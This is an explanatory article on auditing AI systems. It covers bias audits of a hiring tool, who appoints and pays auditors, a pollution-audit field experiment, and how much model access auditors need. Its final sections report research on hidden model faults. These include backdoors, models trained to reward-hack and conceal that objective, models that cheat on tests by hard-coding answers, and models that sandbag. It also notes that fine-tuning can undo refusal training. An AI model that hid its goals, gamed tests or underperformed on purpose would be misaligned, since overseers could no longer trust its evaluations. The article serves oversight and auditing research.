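# Internal and external audits of AI systems: what they can verify, why companies object, and whether they work

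## What an algorithmic audit is and who carries it out

In an algorithmic audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The standard can be a legal limit on discrimination, an industry norm or a safety promise that the company made. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, scores defendants for their risk of reoffending and recognises faces, and now also the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Some auditors work for the company under examination (the auditee), while others are outsiders who work with or without its permission.

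Algorithmic auditing draws on two traditions that fit together awkwardly. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) connects it to audit studies in the social sciences, which have measured discrimination in housing and employment for decades. Researchers might, for instance, send invented applications to employers without asking them first, and count the callbacks. The other tradition is inspection in accounting and engineering, where the auditor arrives by appointment and reads the files. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition from that tradition of an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the regulations, standards and procedures that apply to them.

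### One hiring tool, one rule, two answers

A screening tool that pymetrics sold to employers shows what an audit involves. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The tool recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and a person would probably never review the applications of those who scored below it.

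An auditor needs a standard to hold this against, and in US employment law the usual one is the four-fifths rule. Take the share of a group that the tool recommends, $s_g$, and divide it by the share for the most-recommended group, $s_{max}$. The result is the impact ratio:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{max}}$$

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant, which means

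$$\frac{|s_g - s_{max}|}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{1}{n_{max}}\right)}} \geq 1.96$$

where $n_g$ and $n_{max}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both together. The second condition makes it harder for a handful of applicants to produce a finding by chance.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the four-fifths rule to records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. The tool passed when all applications were pooled, recommending 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule job by job, and pooling can hide disparities within jobs. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses might look balanced overall. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test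 for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) failed, even after a correction for multiple tests. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

Around 60% of applicants in these figures did not report their race, and adverse impact is a ground for investigating an employer, not proof that the employer broke the law. Still, the same tool passes or fails the same rule depending on whether the auditor counts by vendor or by job. That choice is part of the standard, and an audit report that omits it is hard to interpret.

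### Benchmarks, impact assessments and red-teaming

Three other activities often go by the name of audit.

A benchmark test runs a system on a fixed set of tasks and gives a score. For the hiring tool, the score might measure how accurately the classifier picks out existing employees from a held-back sample. The score alone doesn't establish whether the tool is acceptable, and the test is usually run in a controlled setting before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses Volkswagen's emissions scandal to show that companies can also tune a product to the test.

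An impact assessment is a forecast, usually made by the company before launch, of who the system could affect and how badly. An assessment of a game-based tool for screening applicants might identify a problem for those whose disability slows their hands.

In red-teaming, people attack the system to make it fail. A red team might look for a style of play that earns a recommendation for any job. Finding one shows that the weakness is real, but not finding one could just mean the team ran out of time or ideas.

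An auditor can use all three as evidence. Raji and colleagues place a social impact assessment at the start of their audit procedure and adversarial testing, which is similar to red-teaming, near the end. An audit must also compare the evidence with a standard and reach a conclusion that somebody puts their name to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation so that an auditor can compare them with a standard.

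### Employees, contractors and uninvited outsiders

The auditee's own staff carry out internal audits, and anyone else's audit is external. External audits are either contracted or independent. A contracted audit takes place under an agreement with the auditee, whether or not it involves payment. An independent audit takes place without an agreement, and journalists and academics do most of these. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company under an agreement, so their audits count as contracted.

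The phrase "third-party audit" causes confusion because authors use it for different things. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) reserves it for audits by people with no contractual relationship to the organization they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) does the same, but calls hired outsiders "external", a word that elsewhere covers all outsiders. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article on a policy proposal by the researcher Deb Raji, counts work by hired consultants as internal.

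| Who does the work | Term used from here on | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Cen and Alur | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Internal | First-party | Internal | Internal |
| Outsiders under an agreement | Contracted | Second-party | External | Internal |
| Outsiders with no agreement | Independent | Third-party | Third-party | Third-party |

Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" in nearly the opposite sense, for auditors with deep access to a company's non-public information. In practice, that access requires an agreement with the company, so most of what they propose is contracted auditing.

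Researchers at pymetrics published an analysis of the company's hiring tool, pooled across all positions, and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. Separately, the company paid academics to examine the tool's code and test it on deliberately biased data. They found that the training process constrained each of the seven models they examined to avoid adverse impact. When pymetrics marketed the second study as a "third-party audit", many academics in the community around the conference where the study appeared objected in an open letter, because the company had funded it and several employees were co-authors.

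Even the much larger study by Bommasani and colleagues is contracted in the sense used here, although they call it independent. They worked under a data-use agreement that gave pymetrics 30 days to review each publication and require the removal of confidential information, but no veto over the findings. "Contracted" therefore covers everything from a paid, co-authored study to one where the company gave up nearly all control, so readers can't judge from the label alone how far to trust the result.

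### What the auditor examines

A bias audit checks whether a system treats groups differently or makes errors more often for some groups than for others. New York City has required one for automated hiring tools since 2023. In the best-known independent example, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues treat the episode as a dispute over the standard. That seems right, since each side could be correct about the measure it chose.

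A safety audit checks whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and whether it behaves in unwanted ways, such as pursuing a goal that its user never set. It also checks whether the company's safeguards, such as filters, would catch either problem. Brundage and colleagues add the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

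Safety auditors have no settled equivalent of the four-fifths rule. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, much of the research is based on the assumption that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Auditors can check a company against its own published commitments, but a company that promises very little will then pass easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well, because a developer might claim only that it thought about safety before release, and the public would learn almost nothing from an audit confirming that claim.

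Auditors can also examine either a system or the organisation behind it. At pymetrics, an auditor of the hiring system would test a classifier, while an auditor of the organisation would examine how clients choose the 50 employees whose gameplay trains it, whether anyone checks the impact ratio for each job, and who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the most advanced AI developers as organisations. A model can do harm while the company is still using it only internally, and a good test result for one component doesn't show that the company is well run. Organisational audits cost more because they need documents and interviews as well as a working copy of the model.

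### An internal audit, step by step

The most detailed public description of an internal audit was published in January 2020. Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, designed a five-stage procedure that borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance. They illustrated it with two invented projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

1. Scoping. The auditors settle what the system is for and which principles they will judge it by. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, and barely touch the system itself.
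2. Mapping. They record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and what would follow. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm might separate a family and a missed case might leave a child dead.
3. Collecting documents. The auditors work through a checklist of what the product team should have written down. It includes a model card, which describes a model's intended use and performance, and a datasheet, which describes how a dataset came about. If the paperwork is missing, they can make the team produce it. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
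4. Testing. They go after the failures that the earlier analysis ranked highest, using inputs chosen to provoke them, and then chart each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a summary report. The smile detector goes back for training on more varied faces and can then launch. The child abuse tool may stall or never launch at all.

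Outside auditors usually arrive after release, when the system has already affected people. The main attraction of an internal audit is that it happens earlier, while the company can still drop the product. Amazon did roughly that when it abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found discrimination against women, according to press reports in 2018.

One weakness of the procedure is that it uses the company's own AI principles as the standard, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. The procedure also leaves open which systems deserve an audit. Both worked examples are fictional, so the paper offers a design for an internal audit but no evidence that one works.

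The 2020 design is also dated by now. A smile detector has one purpose, so its auditors can list the ways it might fail, but this is much harder for a general-purpose model. Vadlamani and colleagues describe today's internal teams as auditing training pipelines and datasets, running safety evaluations and red-teaming, often with full access to the model's internals. The model card has grown into the system card, a report that AI companies publish on a new model's behaviour and risks, often with some results from outside testers. Internal staff may have less freedom than the 2020 design assumed. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet release dates.

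### What auditors said about their work

Costanza-Chock and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of the field. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading practitioners and collected 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Among those who specified a role, 12 had done internal audits, 16 contracted audits and 11 independent audits, with some overlap. The sample leans heavily towards the United States and predates the latest generation of AI models, so it is better evidence about how auditors and companies deal with each other than about current auditing methods.

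About 77% of auditors checked accuracy and fairness statistics, while 51% looked at the corporate environment and engineering process behind the system. Only 7% followed a standardised framework, so two audits of the same tool could easily have examined different things.

About 65% of the auditors surveyed had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Most auditors favoured publishing at least part of their results, but when the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality. The auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field tended to be people who had published.

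Almost all respondents (95%) agreed that the law should require audits. This result deserves somewhat less weight because many of them work in auditing and would gain from such a law.

No internal auditor in the survey reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of independent ones did. The groups were too small for the difference between 58% and 50% to mean anything, but the gap between internal auditors and the other two groups is probably real. However, both internal and contracted auditors reported being unable to disclose their results, while most independent auditors did not.

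Internal auditors see more of a system than external auditors do, but outsiders have less reason to believe them. Raji and colleagues, who favour internal audits, concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine and could end up managing its reputation. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), takes a similar view. It says that companies' own evaluations benefit from better access and were more mature at the time, but that companies often keep them private and may go easier on themselves. Requiring companies to publish them might not help much, since some industry groups told the NTIA that firms would then look less hard for faults.

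Outsiders have the reverse problem, and the hiring tool shows how much they depend on the company being audited to solve it. Pymetrics held the records for every position and published a pooled analysis. Academics could analyze the positions separately only because the company gave them the data, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

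## Who appoints, pays and can silence the auditor

A company can hold up to five powers over its auditor: choosing who does the work, paying for it, setting the questions, controlling publication and ending the arrangement. Most external auditors are subject to some of these powers but not others, so they are only partly independent. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, needed pymetrics' records but not its approval of their findings.

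The power to end an auditor's access can matter as much as who pays the auditor. Philanthropy and company payments fund the organisations that assess AI models. An evaluator funded entirely by grants still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release, and Brundage and colleagues think this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could lose them access. A journalist who tests a product uninvited faces no such pressure, but usually sees only what any customer could see.

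*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared US audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. It concluded that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the audit covers and what the auditor can see, and has to do little in response.

### Two audits of hiring software

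HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the consulting firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and controlled its scope. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue then announced the results through its own public relations channels and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. According to Raji and colleagues, accounts of the audit conflicted.

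This can happen even when the auditor is honest. Even if ORCAA answered its narrow question well, HireVue could still have left the public with the impression that someone had checked the whole product. Anyone who wanted to compare the publicity with the report had to accept limits on what they could say about the report.

Academics at Northeastern University carried out a paid audit of pymetrics, which they called a "cooperative audit", and the company helped to frame the questions. Raji and colleagues think this compromised the audit's independence. But the academics published the study at a research conference, so outsiders could read what they had and hadn't tested.

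There is a reasonable case for letting a company help choose an audit's questions, since outsiders may not know where an unfamiliar system is likely to fail. But the choice mattered a lot in the pymetrics audit. The academics' favourable finding was about how pymetrics trained its models, while the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found appeared only in the results for individual jobs.

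### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Two cases are too few to show that these powers change what auditors report. The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment on industrial pollution that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, take air and water samples, and report to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per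 audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant (most of the plants studied) cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
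- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, who never competed for these audits, returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

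Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
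| Audit readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means 75% to 100% of the legal limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

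The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings show that some auditors were still misreporting their numbers. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system, so the improvement was not just because the new system attracted more honest firms.

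Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the measurable improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined, which somewhat overstates the evidence for air. If a few very high readings in the comparison group were errors, the 0.21 estimate is also too high. Capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

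The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, since more honest reports gave the worst polluters reason to fear those penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

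The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The parts also reinforce each other. An auditor could take a flat fee and skip the sampling if nobody checked, and checks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won business.

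Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price, so the plant still funds the audit but no longer has any say over it. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment part of national rules. The rules also bar auditors from checking their own earlier work and create an agency to certify and discipline auditors, but they leave fees to later guidelines.

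### Factory inspections

A second body of evidence is broader but weaker. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at multinational companies' suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm did all the audits on the companies' behalf.

Factory audits found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They found 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before. Teams with more training found more violations, about one more when their best-trained member had taken seven more courses.

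The study compares audits of the same factory, which removes fixed differences such as size or industry. But the payment arrangements weren't assigned at random, so factories may have paid for their own audits when conditions were better. Nobody reinspected the factories to check the violation counts, either. The effect of payment is also far smaller than the change in Gujarat, where the new system also altered how auditors were selected, how their work was checked and the price of audits. Together, the two studies suggest that who pays matters, but that changing the payer wouldn't fix much by itself.

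### What carries over to AI

An auditor who wants repeat business from an AI developer has much the same reason to go easy as one who wanted repeat business from a dye works. The Gujarat case also shows that most audit reports can be unreliable even when the rules require auditors to be certified, limit their tenure and allow them to be struck off.

The remedy is harder to copy for AI safety audits, mainly because it relies on back-checks. The concentration of a pollutant in wastewater has a legal limit, and a second team with the same equipment can measure it again the following week. Another auditor could likewise recompute the impact ratios in a bias audit of a hiring tool from the same records. But a safety audit has no such reference value, and two competent teams may draw quite different behaviour out of the same model, so it's unclear how anyone would pay them for accuracy.

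Gujarat also had between 34 and 42 active audit firms doing roughly interchangeable work. AI safety evaluation has a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes. Brundage and colleagues counted perhaps a few hundred full-time staff across them in January 2026. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because a regulator read the audit reports and could shut plants down. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

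### When the auditor runs on the company's model

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, auditors of AI systems increasingly use AI agents to do some of the checking. An agent may share the blind spots of the system it checks, even if nobody is pressuring the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes.

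- Principal: who controls the auditor. Reviewing one's own work gets 0, a second team in the same organisation 1, an outside firm that the auditee pays 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, 3.
- Substrate: which technical components the auditor's tools share with the system under audit, such as the underlying model, its training data, safety filters and hosting. The same model family and set-up gets 0. A grade of 3 requires that they share no machine-learned component.
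- Evidence: who could have altered the records. The system's own account of itself gets 0 and ordinary logs from the provider 1. Signed logs that an outside party has witnessed get 2, and records from secure hardware that proves which code produced them get 3.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get 0 overall if it used the company's own model to read the company's self-reports. Most rules on independence, including New York City's definition of an independent auditor for hiring tools, cover only the first axis.

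The argument for the substrate axis is a piece of probability. Suppose that reviewers A and B miss a given fault with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, the second term is zero and 1% of faults get past both. The second reviewer then catches 90 of every 100 faults that the first missed. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, and the second reviewer catches only 45 of every 100 that the first missed. With perfect correlation, the second reviewer catches none of them.

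Adding more reviewers of the same sort doesn't help much. For $n$ reviewers with the same correlation between each pair, the effective number of independent opinions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which never exceeds 2 when $\rho$ is 0.5, however many reviewers there are. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes between them, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating AI outputs rather than auditing anything, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it does suggest that buying from a different vendor is no guarantee of a different opinion.

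Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of the faults that the audited system had missed would be caught under different audit arrangements, taking the worst result across four types of fault. An internal team with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records would find and report 51.6% of them, compared with 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family. These figures are not strong evidence for internal audits, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them.

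The calculation assumes that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it catches, against 60% for an internal team. The 90% seems optimistic for a market where auditees can shop around for an auditor. Under Gujarat's old system, back-checks put about 44% of readings over the limit and auditors reported about 16%, so plant-paid auditors disclosed little more than a third of the breaches. Some of them probably never took the sample, so that share isn't strictly comparable with the 90%, which covers only faults the auditor caught. The formulas for correlated errors, which are the more useful part of the paper, don't depend on the 90% figure.

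### Taking the choice away from the company

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors other than having the audited company pay them directly: an industry levy, a regulator-run pool, payments from large customers in high-stakes sectors, or payments from insurers. They find insurers especially promising because an insurer loses money if an auditor understates the risk. But this incentive applies only to losses the insurer would have to cover, and some of the harms that worry safety auditors may never lead to a claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model and say there is little evidence on the alternatives.

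Pooled fees do not change who chooses the auditor, and car inspections show why that matters. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to a testing station that fails their car. Raji and colleagues use this evidence to argue that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should at least pay the auditor.

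Having a regulator assign auditors addresses a company's power both to choose and to dismiss its auditor, but it requires a law. Brundage and colleagues found in their survey that developers took part in most safety evaluations voluntarily, and a company can decline a voluntary audit if it dislikes the auditor it is assigned. The regulator also has to know enough to choose a suitable auditor for each company.

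Overseeing auditors can work even where companies still choose them. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Enron had also been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. The PCAOB inspects the work of financial auditors and can punish them. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it wasn't allowed to inspect. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Of the proposed remedies, this is the closest to Gujarat's back-checks, although an AI overseer would often have to judge an auditor's methods, whereas the engineering colleges could just repeat the measurements.

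Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits, because auditors may be reluctant to annoy a likely future employer. In AI, they would also exclude many of the people who know how the systems work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company. They see a similar difficulty with limits on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but there may be too few leading AI developers for a specialist auditor to stay below that.

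Forced rotation of auditors has a mixed record. One study of financial auditing found that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a new lead partner arrived, which suggests that new partners help find errors, but it found few other benefits. A new auditor also has to learn about the client, and understanding a large platform's data could itself take a long time.

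These difficulties are most of the argument for letting companies choose their auditors. The developer knows whether its model needs specialists in biology, cybersecurity or deceptive behaviour, and an auditor assigned at random could easily lack that expertise. The developer can also sign a contract in time for a release, while a public body might still be drawing up a shortlist. And because there are so few qualified auditors, any rule that disqualifies some of them could prevent an audit altogether.

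The shortage of auditors is real, but it is a weaker argument for letting companies choose their own than it first appears. A regulator could assign auditors by specialism from a pre-approved list, and standard contracts would save negotiating time whoever chooses the auditor. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for random assignment than the researchers could use, at least partly because the fee covered the cost of the work. In several of the US systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, companies do choose and pay their own outside auditors, but all of those systems require the auditor to be accredited. Developers who cite them as a precedent for choosing their own auditors would have to accept accreditation too.

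## What auditors find when they see more of a system

Even an auditor whom the company can't pick or dismiss may see only what the company allows. Companies often limit access to protect trade secrets, and for years both sides argued mainly from what each kind of access makes possible in principle. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much access helps by building models with known faults, giving auditors different levels of access, and counting how often the auditors find the faults. The most systematic attempt, Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), varied access, the number of queries and computing power together. How much access helps depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

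### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added a fourth.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run test sets, and search for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability the model gave each word | Use those probabilities to guide the search |
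| White-box | The whole model: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and the ability to train it further | Attack the model more efficiently, study how it reaches an answer, and look for abilities that training has suppressed |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Trace faults to their causes, and aim tests at what the company missed |

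An auditor with black-box access to the pymetrics hiring tool could submit invented gameplay and see whom the tool recommended. Grey-box access might add the score behind each recommendation, and white-box access would show how the classifier computed that score. The auditor would need outside-the-box access to find out how a client had chosen the 50 employees whose gameplay trained the classifier.

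Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds of access, since an auditor can have every document and no working model, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe a useful halfway arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separately rate auditors' access to a model, their information about it and their time to evaluate it. They combine the first two ratings into three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a release with much greater abilities. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive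 information for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the audit.

Auditors need time to fix broken tests, repeat tests and design new ones for the model they are auditing. Two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was probably too short for much of that work, no matter how much of the system they could see.

### The argument against relying on black-box audits

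When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box, meaning that auditors could only query a model and see its outputs. The researchers' main objection to such audits is that one bad output shows that a fault exists, but no finite number of good outputs shows that it doesn't, at least without further assumptions. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which an auditor is unlikely to type by chance. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

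White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can calculate the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to find inputs that cause a failure, whereas a black-box auditor has to use trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks that researchers developed on openly available models and then tried on the closed ones.

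Auditors can also search for dangerous abilities by training a model further, which is called fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore check whether it is still able to do what it was trained to refuse.

Casper and colleagues also hope that auditors can examine a model's internals to learn that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor could only collect examples in which it didn't. If the auditor couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. But a capable model's activations probably encode the user's stated politics whether or not it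 panders, so this test would often be inconclusive.

Outside-the-box access helps in more ordinary ways. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data knows which biases to look for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Outsiders can also see from internal test results what the company has already tested.

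The case for white-box attacks was weaker for language models than for image classifiers even in 2024. Gradients are harder to use on text because an attacker can't adjust a word gradually, as they can a pixel. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. They stress that the results of black-box audits reflect how the system will behave in use, and that the same method works on any model. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor who can see inside a model still needs to run it.

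### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game, at Anthropic, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means aiming for high scores from whatever is grading it in training instead of doing what its developers intended. They also trained it not to disclose that objective.

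Three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API (an interface for software). This fits what Casper and colleagues had argued, but four teams are a small sample. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it is also unclear which of the two made the difference.

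Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that do the auditors' work, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare auditing tools across 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four versions, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

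The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box. One makes the model continue raw text without the usual chat format (58.0%), another makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and a third supplies the opening words of the reply (51.6%). All three worked this well only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, and otherwise did no better than ordinary chat.

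One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but getting the model to write the user's message did. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked whether the model treated such users differently. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

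White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more robustly not to admit their faults, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

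These results count against the view that auditors need white-box access above all, but they don't refute it, because the agent often had the right internal evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A white-box tool picked up features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating, which a more capable auditor might have caught.

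The tools that performed best also require more access than "black-box" suggests. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't remove the chat format or write the start of the reply, so an outside auditor would need the company's permission to use these tools. A company can give that permission much more easily than it can share a copy of the weights.

On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who finds nothing in such a model has learned very little, even with white-box access.

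### False accusations

AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an agent could report nine problems that a model doesn't have and still succeed. A real auditor also has to recognise when a model is sound.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills. Some of the models were sandbagging, or performing below their true ability on tests, while others were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. The auditors misjudged most of the models, including several of the harmless ones. Activations gave better leads than transcripts, but the odd habits caused false alarms in both.

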